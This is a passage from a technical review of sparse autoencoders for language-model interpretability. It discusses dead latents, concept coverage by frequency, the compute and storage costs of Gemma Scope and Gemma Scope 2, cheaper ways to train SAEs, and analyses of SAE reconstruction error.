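Gao and colleagues combined the transposed initialisation with an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on whatever the rest of the dictionary misses:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the SAE leaves on the current token, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Among the flagged latents, take the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the highest values, typically 512, and decode them into an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error.
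4. Add $\alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the training loss, with $\alpha$ typically 1/32.

A flagged latent thus gets a gradient even when live latents have larger activations. Once it models part of the error well, it can become one of the $k$ active latents and return to normal training. The extra step adds only about 10% to the compute, because it reuses values the encoder has already calculated.

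Gao and colleagues found up to 90% of latents dead in SAEs trained without remedies, compared with 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary. The 90% comes from a different experiment, which used SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small. The comparison with Sonnet is also imperfect, because OpenAI used a different model, activation function and training data. Still, OpenAI's dictionary had about 15.6 million live latents, while Anthropic's had under 12 million despite being twice as wide.

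Simon and colleagues point out that the auxiliary loss applies a ReLU to the dead latents first, so a latent that is negative on every input still receives no gradient. In their experiments, the loss mainly prevented more latents from dying during training, when live latents shrink and some drop below zero. Other latents are dead from the start because of a large constant offset. Simon and colleagues remove this offset by setting the SAE's bias to the average activation before training, which adds no compute when the SAE runs.

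### Results from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for January describes two further changes. The first is a very small penalty on every latent that does not fire, so that an inactive latent always has a gradient pulling it towards its threshold. The second sets the initial biases so that each latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/M$ of tokens. With $M$ = 34 million latents, that is one token in about 3,400, far more often than the average latent can fire once training has reduced L0 to a few hundred. Anthropic considers both changes important for avoiding dead latents but did not publish the share of latents that were dead after using them.

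Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents for each language model they tested. High rates of dead latents remained only in protein, genomic and vision models. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a similar result with embeddings from Google's Gemini, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. In a dictionary of 9,216 latents with 64 active, the auxiliary loss reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4%.

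Dead latents are harder to revive in very sparse dictionaries. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), SAEs with fewer active latents took much longer to revive their dead ones, especially in wide dictionaries, and some never revived them all. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data and found that dead latents persisted at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents did fire, but too rarely for the test to detect.

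Most of the 65% of latents that were dead on Sonnet therefore seem to be the result of an engineering fault that researchers have since learned to avoid. The evidence is strongest for small dictionaries, and the largest dictionary in these results is OpenAI's, with 16 million latents. Many latents could still die in a dictionary of hundreds of millions.

### Concepts without a latent

Even a dictionary with no dead latents can lack a latent for something the model can recall. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-latent dictionary. For each concept, they ran a prompt that named it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically described the concept. The test can miss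 a latent that falls outside the top five or has a poor explanation, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the model could represent by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. The spliced model might still handle the city correctly, in which case the missing latent would reduce interpretability more than accuracy.

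Whether a concept gets its own latent depends mostly on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each dictionary they looked for the frequency at which a concept is as likely as not to have a latent. It was consistently a little below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

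In the 1-million dictionary this is about one occurrence per million tokens, and in the 34-million dictionary about one per 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion *live* latents. Templeton and colleagues suggest the pattern may be related to Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If dictionaries cover the most common concepts first, a dictionary with ten times as many latents reaches concepts ten times rarer.

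This rule limits how much reviving dead latents can help. If all 34 million latents had been alive, the dictionary would have covered concepts about three times rarer than it did. That is a useful gain, but small compared with what it would take to cover facts that appear once in a billion tokens. The rule also implies that some of the 65% of latents counted as dead may have worked but fired rarely. If firings are independent, a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens on average has a 43% chance of not firing during a 10-million-token test.

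The frequencies come from text similar to both Sonnet's training data and the SAE's, so the study can't show which matters. If it's the SAE's data, researchers could find a rare concept with less compute by training the SAE on text that mentions it often. One reply to the LessWrong post reports an SAE trained only on chess data, in which all the latents were about chess. Choosing the training text this way wouldn't help with concepts that nobody thought to look for.

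Some of the latents added by widening a dictionary split existing concepts into more specific ones, while others represent new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. They also found earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. The LessWrong post raises the concern that widening may also lose concepts. Of 22 safety-relevant features from the 1-million-latent dictionary, it found only 7 among the published examples from the 34-million-latent one. But a commenter objected that Anthropic's list was probably not exhaustive, so many of the other 15 may exist in the larger dictionary without being listed.

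### The cost of a complete dictionary

Nobody knows how many features Sonnet has. Commenters on the LessWrong post assumed a model of about 70 billion parameters and, using three different arguments, estimated 8.5 million, 67 million and 500 million features. Templeton and colleagues gave no estimate, but thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even in the one layer they studied.

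Training compute grows faster than the number of latents. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, as Templeton and colleagues assume, then the training text must grow in proportion to the number of concepts. Compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so it grows with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take 85 times as many latents and about 7,000 times the compute, even if the share of dead latents stayed the same.

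Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model itself, though they did not measure this. Google's Gemma Scope suites cover every layer of some smaller models but did not aim to find every feature. Templeton and colleagues called the compute required untenable and proposed two ways to reduce it. One is to train wide dictionaries with less compute by using a mixture of experts, which computes only part of a network for each input. The other is to learn rare features from fewer examples, perhaps by using gradients from the language model. A mixture of experts alone would lower the compute per token but would still need enough text to contain the rare concepts.

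## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2: the cost of covering every layer

OpenAI and Anthropic each described SAEs for a single layer of one large model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, covered every layer of two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B (2.6 and 9.2 billion parameters). A typical SAE in the suite took about 0.01% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, but the suite had over 2,000 SAEs, which together took about 15% of that compute.

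Lieberum and colleagues wanted SAEs on every layer for circuit analysis, which traces how latents in one layer affect latents in later ones. They trained SAEs at three sites in each layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, which makes 204 sites. Each site has an SAE with 16,384 latents and a wider one, with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 on Gemma 2 9B. The team also trained SAEs with about a million latents at three layers of each model, and a few SAEs on Gemma 2 27B.

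The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions of each trained with different sparsity penalties. The narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. All of them use JumpReLU, partly because it takes little compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that JumpReLU handles each latent separately, whereas TopK has to partly sort the latents to find the largest.

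### The cost of one SAE

Take the SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 dimensions. Its encoder and decoder together have

$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 3{,}584 \approx 9.4 \times 10^{8} \text{ parameters}$$

Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. For 8 billion tokens the total is

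$$6 \times 9.4 \times 10^{8} \times 8 \times 10^{9} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

A stricter count gives five operations instead of six, because training the encoder doesn't require a gradient for its input. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, take 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, the full run of about 2 million batches takes about a day. Training Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens took $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the six-operation count, or about 10,000 times as many as training the autoencoder.

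### Why storage and disk speed matter

The training data for an SAE take up far more space than the text they come from. A token of text is one integer, but its activation is a list of 3,584 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, 8 billion tokens fill

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

or 104 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Lieberum and colleagues round this to 100. It covers only one site. All sites of both models need about 17 pebibytes, at 1,024 tebibytes each. Longer runs, the 27-billion-parameter model and some spare data bring the total to about 20.

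The disks also have to be fast. A batch of 4,096 activations is 59 MB, and the chips finish one every 45 milliseconds, so a single run reads 1.3 GB per second. Narrower SAEs need less computation per token and can use data even faster. Five runs with different sparsity penalties would each read the same data, so the team set up servers that read each batch once, hold it in memory and pass it to every run at that site.

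Instead of storing activations, the team could rerun the language model whenever it trains an SAE. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so running 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B takes $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, over three times as many as training the SAE. But one pass produces activations for all 126 sites, so saving them reduces the compute per site to under 3% of what training one SAE takes.

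Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them one more time. They expect this to hold in general, but generating activations during training makes more sense if disks are slow or scarce, or if researchers know all the settings in advance and can train every SAE at once. DeepMind's team wanted to be able to retrain SAEs with new settings at any time.

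Using 16-bit numbers would halve the storage. Lieberum and colleagues found that running the trained SAEs and the language model in 16 bits had a negligible effect on the loss gap, but they trained the SAEs only in 32 bits and left open whether training would work at lower precision.

### Two figures for the total compute

The Gemma Scope paper puts the suite's compute at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. In DeepMind's announcement, Lieberum and colleagues instead give about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, the two figures agree:

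$$0.20 \times 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{22}$$

$$0.15 \times 6 \times (9.24 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.7 \times 10^{22}$$

The 15% would be lower if it included all the compute used to produce Gemma 2 9B. That model was trained on the predictions of a larger one, a method called distillation, and the announcement excludes the compute for generating those predictions. If the larger model had 27 billion parameters, running it over 8 trillion tokens would have taken about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, nearly as many as training Gemma 2 9B. The suite's share would then be about 8%.

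Neither figure comes with a list of what it includes for the SAEs, but the released dictionaries allow a rough check. The table includes one version of each SAE in the main release and assumes six operations per parameter per token.

| Model and number of latents | SAEs | Tokens per SAE | Parameters, total | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 78 | 4 billion | 5.7 billion | $0.14 \times 10^{21}$ |
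| Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 | 78 | 8 billion | 22.7 billion | $1.09 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,384 | 126 | 4 billion | 15.5 billion | $0.37 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 | 126 | 8 billion | 124 billion | $5.95 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 1 million | 6 | 16 billion | 37 billion | $3.56 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Gemma 2 27B, 131,072 | 3 | 8 billion | 3.6 billion | $0.17 \times 10^{21}$ |
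| Total | 417 | | 209 billion | $11.3 \times 10^{21}$ |

Five versions of each SAE would take $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, 85 to 90% of the official totals. Generating the activations once adds only about 1%, so it makes little difference whether the official totals include it. The remainder is too small to cover many failed runs or searches for good settings, so the official totals probably exclude most of these, and the whole project would have used more compute. This conclusion is uncertain because the wide dictionaries may have more or fewer versions than the narrow ones.

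The share also depends on how many tokens the language model was trained on. By this estimate, training the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B took about 10% as much compute as training the model itself. For Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on only 2 trillion tokens, the share was about 40%.

Wide dictionaries take a lot of compute to train. The six with a million latents each account for almost a third of the operations in the table. Training dictionaries of that width at all 126 sites of Gemma 2 9B would have taken $9.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations for a single sparsity level, more than the whole suite took. Five sparsity levels would have taken more than training the model did. This fits Anthropic's expectation that finding all the features in every layer would take more compute than the original training.

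All of this compute was needed only once, and anyone can now download the SAEs for free. Running an SAE inside a language model takes additional compute on every token, which matters more for whether SAEs could make models more efficient.

### Loss gaps at the three sites

Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs add more loss than those on MLP or attention outputs, despite a similar FVU. Lieberum and colleagues plot these gaps against L0 but don't tabulate the values. The thirty-fold difference on Gemma-7B suggests how large the effect can be.

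Equal FVU can go with such different gaps because FVU divides the error by the variance at the SAE's own site. Suppose the MLP output has a share $\rho$ of the residual stream's variance. An SAE on the stream leaves an error of $\text{FVU}$ times the stream's variance, and an SAE on the MLP output leaves only

$$\rho \times \text{FVU}$$

times that variance. If $\rho$ were 2% and both SAEs had an FVU of 0.2, the errors would be 20% and 0.4% of the stream's variance, a fifty-fold difference. The MLP SAE also leaves the contributions of all earlier layers untouched. The comparison is less direct for attention, because Gemma Scope's attention SAEs read the heads' outputs before a matrix multiplication and a normalisation. These steps can enlarge or shrink an error before it reaches the stream.

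He et al. found a different ranking on Qwen3-1.7B, where attention SAEs preserved the model's performance worst. They suggest that attention outputs depend more on context, so errors in them do more harm. The measure may also explain the ranking. They describe it as how far the spliced model recovers its original performance. If it is a form of loss recovered, it favours the residual stream, as loss recovered did on Gemma-7B. Their attention SAEs also read the output after the matrix multiplication instead of before it.

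The two studies also differ on how fidelity changes with depth. Lieberum and colleagues report that it changes smoothly from layer to layer. In the Qwen3-1.7B study, SAEs on the residual stream and MLP outputs did well at the first two layers, much worse at the next three, and gradually better after that.

The type of text also affects the gap. In tests by Lieberum and colleagues, SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics exercises and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The researchers suspect the SAEs did worst on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English text.

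Reconstruction error is close to zero for the first few tokens of a passage and then rises quickly. On the residual stream it keeps rising and levels off gradually, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that later tokens are harder to reconstruct. The loss gap was also slightly lower on the first few tokens, but the measurements were too noisy to show a clear trend.

### Gemma Scope 2

In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give SAE research lower priority, after SAEs did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. That December it nevertheless released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a larger suite that covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and training over a trillion parameters. The release announcement gives no figure for compute.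 The first suite would also total about a trillion parameters if the SAEs at every sparsity level were counted, so the parameter count doesn't show how much larger the second suite is.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write that they are less excited about new SAE designs than about using SAEs to analyse circuits and debug strange behaviour. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. The new sparsity penalty aims at a chosen number of active latents, $L_0^{*}$:

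$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{*}}\left(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^{*}\right)^2$$

Researchers can now set the number of active latents in advance, whereas with the earlier penalty they chose $\lambda$ and found out the number afterwards. The SAEs that cover every layer come in two versions, with targets of 10 and 100 active latents.

FVU and loss gaps at the three sites follow the same pattern as in the first suite. McDougall and colleagues again plot the gaps without listing values. On Gemma 3 1B, wider dictionaries and more active latents both improved fidelity and had little effect on how interpretable the latents were. A few SAEs also had a short extra stage of training on the language model's output.

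#### Dictionaries that span several layers

Gemma Scope 2 also includes dictionaries that cover several layers at once. If a feature persists through many layers, each layer's SAE needs its own latent for it. In a crosscoder, a latent reads the activation at one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the input to one MLP layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer and later ones.

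This takes many more weights, because each latent needs a decoder direction for every layer it writes to. With $L$ layers and $F$ latents reading from each, the number of directions is

$$F \times \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

compared with $F \times L$ for separate SAEs. That is 13.5 times as many for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, and it would be 31.5 times as many for the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. For all five they trained crosscoders on four selected layers, which need just 2.5 times as many directions as four SAEs.

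Computation can grow more slowly than the number of weights. Sparse kernels, which OpenAI used to skip multiplications by zero, fetch only the directions of the active latents. If $K$ latents are active, the decoder adds up at most $K \times L$ directions, so its work grows in proportion to the number of layers, $L$, rather than $L^2$. The weights still have to fit in memory, and McDougall and colleagues split them across many chips.

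These kernels work best when the number of active latents is known in advance. McDougall and colleagues therefore typically trained multi-layer dictionaries with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per batch of tokens, and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards. The paper is inconsistent about how much the final suite relied on the kernels. Its introduction presents them as part of the solution, but an appendix describes them as an experiment and reports no benefit from extending them to JumpReLU SAEs. McDougall and colleagues most likely used them for the multi-layer dictionaries but not for the single-layer SAEs.

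The team also saved training time by building the multi-layer dictionaries from finished SAEs:

1. Start with the SAE at the earliest layer and copy a selection of its latents.
2. For each copied latent, find the most similar latents at later layers and exclude them, so that the new dictionary doesn't contain the same concept twice.
3. Repeat this at each later layer.
4. Train the combined dictionary, starting with many active latents and lowering the target over 50,000 steps.

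In one crosscoder, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that the single-layer SAEs had already learned much of what the crosscoder needed. McDougall and colleagues report that the method shortened training but don't say by how much.

### Cheaper ways to train

Similar layers can also share one SAE. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, measured the angles between the activations of different layers, grouped layers with similar activations and trained one SAE per group. If generating the activations takes compute $A$ and training one SAE takes $T$, using $G$ groups reduces the total compute for $L$ layers from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$.

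The test used three small Pythia models. The table gives the loss increase as a percentage of the original model's cross-entropy, and its last column shows the result when the same compute went to a smaller SAE for every layer.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved | Loss increase, shared SAEs | Loss increase, smaller SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 6.01% | 7.37% |
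| Pythia 410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 5.94% | 7.10% |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 6.43% | 8.10% |

Full-size SAEs for every layer did only slightly better than the shared ones, with a loss increase about 0.62 percentage points lower and an FVU about 0.015 lower. So Ghilardi and colleagues saved about half the compute with slightly lower fidelity, at least on models of up to a billion parameters.

Grouping layers reduces compute by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of SAEs, because generating activations takes the same compute either way. Grouping could save more in a suite like Gemma Scope, where generating activations takes only about 1% of the total compute. It would work less well if neighbouring layers in larger models are less alike, which the study did not test.

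Each dictionary can also be made smaller, but so far this reduces accuracy much more. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) limits each latent's direction to a few randomly chosen dimensions, sets the rest to zero, and reuses the decoder's weights in the encoder. On layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, each of 16,384 latents used only 7 of the 2,048 dimensions, which left 293 times fewer decoder weights to learn.

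This SAE scored 82.8% on loss recovered, compared with 98.3% for an ordinary one. Mendoza-Smith describes this as retaining 84% of the ordinary SAE's score, but the loss gap is about ten times as large:

$$\frac{1 - 0.828}{1 - 0.983} \approx 10$$

The division is valid because both SAEs are at the same layer of the same model, so the loss added by deleting the activation cancels out. Even with 102 dimensions per latent, which cuts the decoder weights by a factor of 20, the gap was almost five times that of the ordinary SAE.

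Part of the problem is the encoder. When Mendoza-Smith replaced it with a search that picks latents one at a time and readjusts their values after each choice, loss recovered rose from 82.8% to 90.1%. But the search processed only 13,000 tokens per second, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

An ordinary dictionary with only 240 latents had as many decoder weights as an expander dictionary with 30 dimensions per latent, and it recovered slightly more loss (90.6% versus 89.4%). These comparisons are preliminary because the study's standard training set had just 200,000 tokens. Mendoza-Smith reports savings in parameters and storage, which don't show that training a full suite would take less compute.

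Reusing existing SAEs can avoid much of the training. Chat models are usually base models that developers have trained further, so SAEs trained on the base model may still work. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by splicing SAEs for the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version and measuring the loss on the chat model's own responses. The loss rose only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the chat model.

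The difference in FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the base model's SAEs miss some features specific to chat, but that these features have little effect on predicting the next token. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained the base model's SAEs further on chat data, which took less training than starting from scratch.

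## Gemma 2: the error that wider dictionaries leave

Gemma Scope has SAEs of very different widths on the same layers of Gemma 2, so researchers can check which errors disappear as a dictionary grows. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used these SAEs to study dark matter, the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. In a middle layer of each of two models, they found a component of the error that stayed about the same size at every width, much like the irreducible term in OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4. The component shrank somewhat in the four other layers they report, so it is still unclear how much of the error is permanent.

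### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues took SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B from Gemma Scope, and for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from Llama Scope, a similar suite. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and left out the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Of the remaining 247,000 activations, they used 150,000 to fit linear regressions and the rest to test them.

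The regressions predict the SAE's error $e = x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. One predicts only the squared length of the error, and the other predicts the whole vector:

$$\|e\|_2^2 \approx a \cdot x, \qquad\qquad e \approx Bx$$

Here $a$ is a vector with one weight per dimension of the residual stream, and $B$ is a square matrix. Both regressions also have a constant term. The score is $R^2$, the share of the test data's variance that the prediction explains.

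Engels and colleagues could predict the length of the error well, with a reported $R^2$ of 70 to 95%, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the model's loss on the token, did clearly worse.

A sum of sparse features would behave like this. Suppose the error is $e = \sum_i w_i y_i$, where the directions $y_i$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and each $w_i$ is either zero or a fixed strength $s_i$. Then $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$, and

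$$\|e\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 = \sum_i s_i w_i = \Big(\sum_i s_i y_i\Big)\cdot e$$

which is a linear function of $e$. It is also a linear function of $x$ if the rest of the activation is perpendicular to these directions. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so for them the prediction can only be approximate. The high scores therefore suggest that much of the error consists of ordinary features that the SAE has not learned.

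The whole error vector was harder to predict, with an $R^2$ between 15% and 72%. The $R^2$ was lower for wider dictionaries and for a higher L0. Shrinkage could explain part of this predictability, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But shrinkage alone would make $Bx$ point in almost the same direction as $x$, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was around 0.5.

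### Splitting the error into three parts

Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. They measure the nonlinear error by adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction and computing the variance that is still unexplained:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\; \hat{x} + Bx) \approx (1 - R^2_B)\,\text{FVU}$$

where $R^2_B$ is the score of the regression that predicts the error vector. Take an invented example. An SAE has an FVU of 0.30, and half of its error is linearly predictable, so its nonlinear FVU is 0.15. A wider one has an FVU of 0.20, but only a quarter of its error is predictable, so its nonlinear FVU is again 0.15.

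Something close to this happened at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At a fixed L0, wider dictionaries had smaller errors, and nearly all of the reduction came from the linear part of the error. The same held for individual tokens, and small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

To estimate what an even wider dictionary would leave, Engels and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the total FVU of the SAEs at layer 20 with an L0 of about 60. Write $\text{FVU}_\infty$ for that constant and $M$ for the number of latents. The unexplained variance then has three parts:

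$$\text{FVU}(M) = \underbrace{\text{FVU}(M) - \text{FVU}_\infty}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\text{FVU}_\infty - \text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}}_{\text{lasting linear error}} + \underbrace{\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Absent features are the part of the error that more latents would eventually capture. The fitted constant was higher than the nonlinear FVU, so if both trends continue, some linear error would also remain in a very wide dictionary.

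That assumption is doubtful outside the two middle layers. At the other four layers (5 and 19 in the 2B model, 9 and 31 in the 9B model), the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. The decline is uncertain because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at these layers, but a pattern that holds at only two of six layers can't be treated as general. Llama Scope has only one L0 and two widths per layer, which is too few to settle the question. Even where width made no difference, the nonlinear error shrank when more latents were active per token, so it is constant only for a fixed L0.

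#### What the parts might consist of

Engels and colleagues propose a model of activations that could produce this split. An activation is a sparse sum of $n$ features plus a term $\text{Dense}(x)$, which stands for anything that a few directions can't represent. The SAE learns the $M$ most common features imperfectly, with activations $\hat{w}_i$ and directions $\hat{y}_i$ that differ from the true ones. Its error is then

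$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>M} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \;\text{Dense}(x)\; + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le M} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

They suspect that the linear error is mostly absent features and $\text{Dense}(x)$, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, meaning mistakes the SAE makes on features it has learned.

To check this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, because they knew every feature in them. They added noise to these activations to imitate $\text{Dense}(x)$, passed them through the SAE again, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. Each estimate's correlation with the other kind of noise was at most 0.14. The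 method did not work on sums of random directions, so the labels are reliable only if the model's real features are arranged much like the SAE's latents.

### How different the linear and nonlinear errors are

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the two parts of the error really differ. They chose an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each error. The FVU was about 0.54 for the SAE trained on the linear error and 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used them to predict where the latents would fire. The latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher. Across 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error,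 which again suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer sparse features.

These differences are all in the same direction, but the two between the new SAEs are small. A sparse dictionary also explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error (an FVU of 0.59), so this error may still contain some ordinary features.

Engels and colleagues replaced the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of its error, and measured how much of the loss gap disappeared. Adding back either part closed a share of the gap roughly proportional to that part's size, though the linear part may have closed slightly more. So if half of an SAE's error is nonlinear, eliminating all of the linear error would close only about half of the gap.

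A side channel, which is a linear map that bypasses the dictionary, could capture linear error. For Gemma 2 9B, the full matrix $B$ would add only $3{,}584^2$, or about 12.8 million, weights to the roughly 117 million in an SAE with 16,384 latents. But if researchers trained an unrestricted side channel together with the SAE, it could copy the whole activation and leave nothing for the dictionary to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest a low-rank channel, which passes on only a few directions.

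### Two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

An SAE's encoder selects latents with a single matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function, so its selection may often be poor. Engels and colleagues kept the trained decoder and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that adds latents step by step to reduce the remaining error. It used as many latents on each token as the original SAE. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. They think gradient pursuit mainly fixes easy errors such as shrinkage.

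The small improvement suggests that the encoder isn't the main problem in these SAEs. It could still be, because gradient pursuit is greedy and can miss the best combination of latents. The encoder can also matter more in other designs, as it did in Mendoza-Smith's very sparse dictionaries.

The second attempt used SAEs on the components that feed into layer 20 (the previous layer's residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs). Linear predictions from their reconstructions explained 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. The reconstruction at layer 20 explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but this number is misleading because the nonlinear error, $x - \hat{x} - Bx$, contains the reconstruction by definition.

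### Whether SAE errors are worse than random ones

FVU depends only on the size of an error, but some directions matter far more to the model than others. Gurnee, in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), reported that SAE errors do unusually large damage for their size. He worked with GPT-2 small:

1. Replace an activation with its reconstruction, which lies at some distance $\varepsilon$ from it.
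2. Replace the same activation with a randomly chosen point at the same distance $\varepsilon$.
3. Compare how much each replacement changes the model's next-token probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

On the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Shrinkage did not account for the difference. The accumulation of errors over many tokens did not either, because the difference remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. He concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that reducing the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful.

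The random points may have been too weak a comparison, though. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that only 100 of the 768 dimensions affect the output and that they contain 90% of the variance. A random error would have about 13% of its squared length in those dimensions. An error of the same length that resembles real variation would have 90% there and, if both errors are small, about seven times the effect on the output. A ratio of 2 to 4.5 could therefore arise without anything odd about SAEs.

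Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already tried a more realistic baseline. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and moved each activation $x$ towards such a vector $z$. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this adds a multiple of $z - x$, which also removes some of the original activation, and that the removal itself has a large effect. They instead used the difference between two generated vectors, $z_1 - z_2$, or between two other real activations. Heimersheim later noted on the earlier post that he had become less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

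With the new baselines, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful on average. At layer 6 they had nearly the same effect as the matched random vectors across a wide range of L0. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim didn't explain why. So the claim that SAE errors are pathological has lost most of its support, at least for GPT-2 small. The loss gap is unchanged, since SAE errors still do more damage than evenly spread noise of the same size. But their similarity to the new baselines means that they fall in directions along which real activations vary, as one would expect if they consist partly of missing features.

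### Explanations for the error that remains

Some proposed explanations imply that no sparse linear dictionary could remove the error with a reasonable number of active latents. Others imply only that current SAEs have the wrong training objective or design.

#### Wrong directions

Introduced error can come from wrong activation values or from wrong dictionary directions. Gradient pursuit can correct only the values, and it left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so wrong directions are the more likely source. SAEs can learn wrong directions and still reconstruct well, as they did on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. If the same happens in Gemma 2, the error comes from how the SAEs are trained, and a better objective could lower it with the same architecture.

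#### Features spread over several layers

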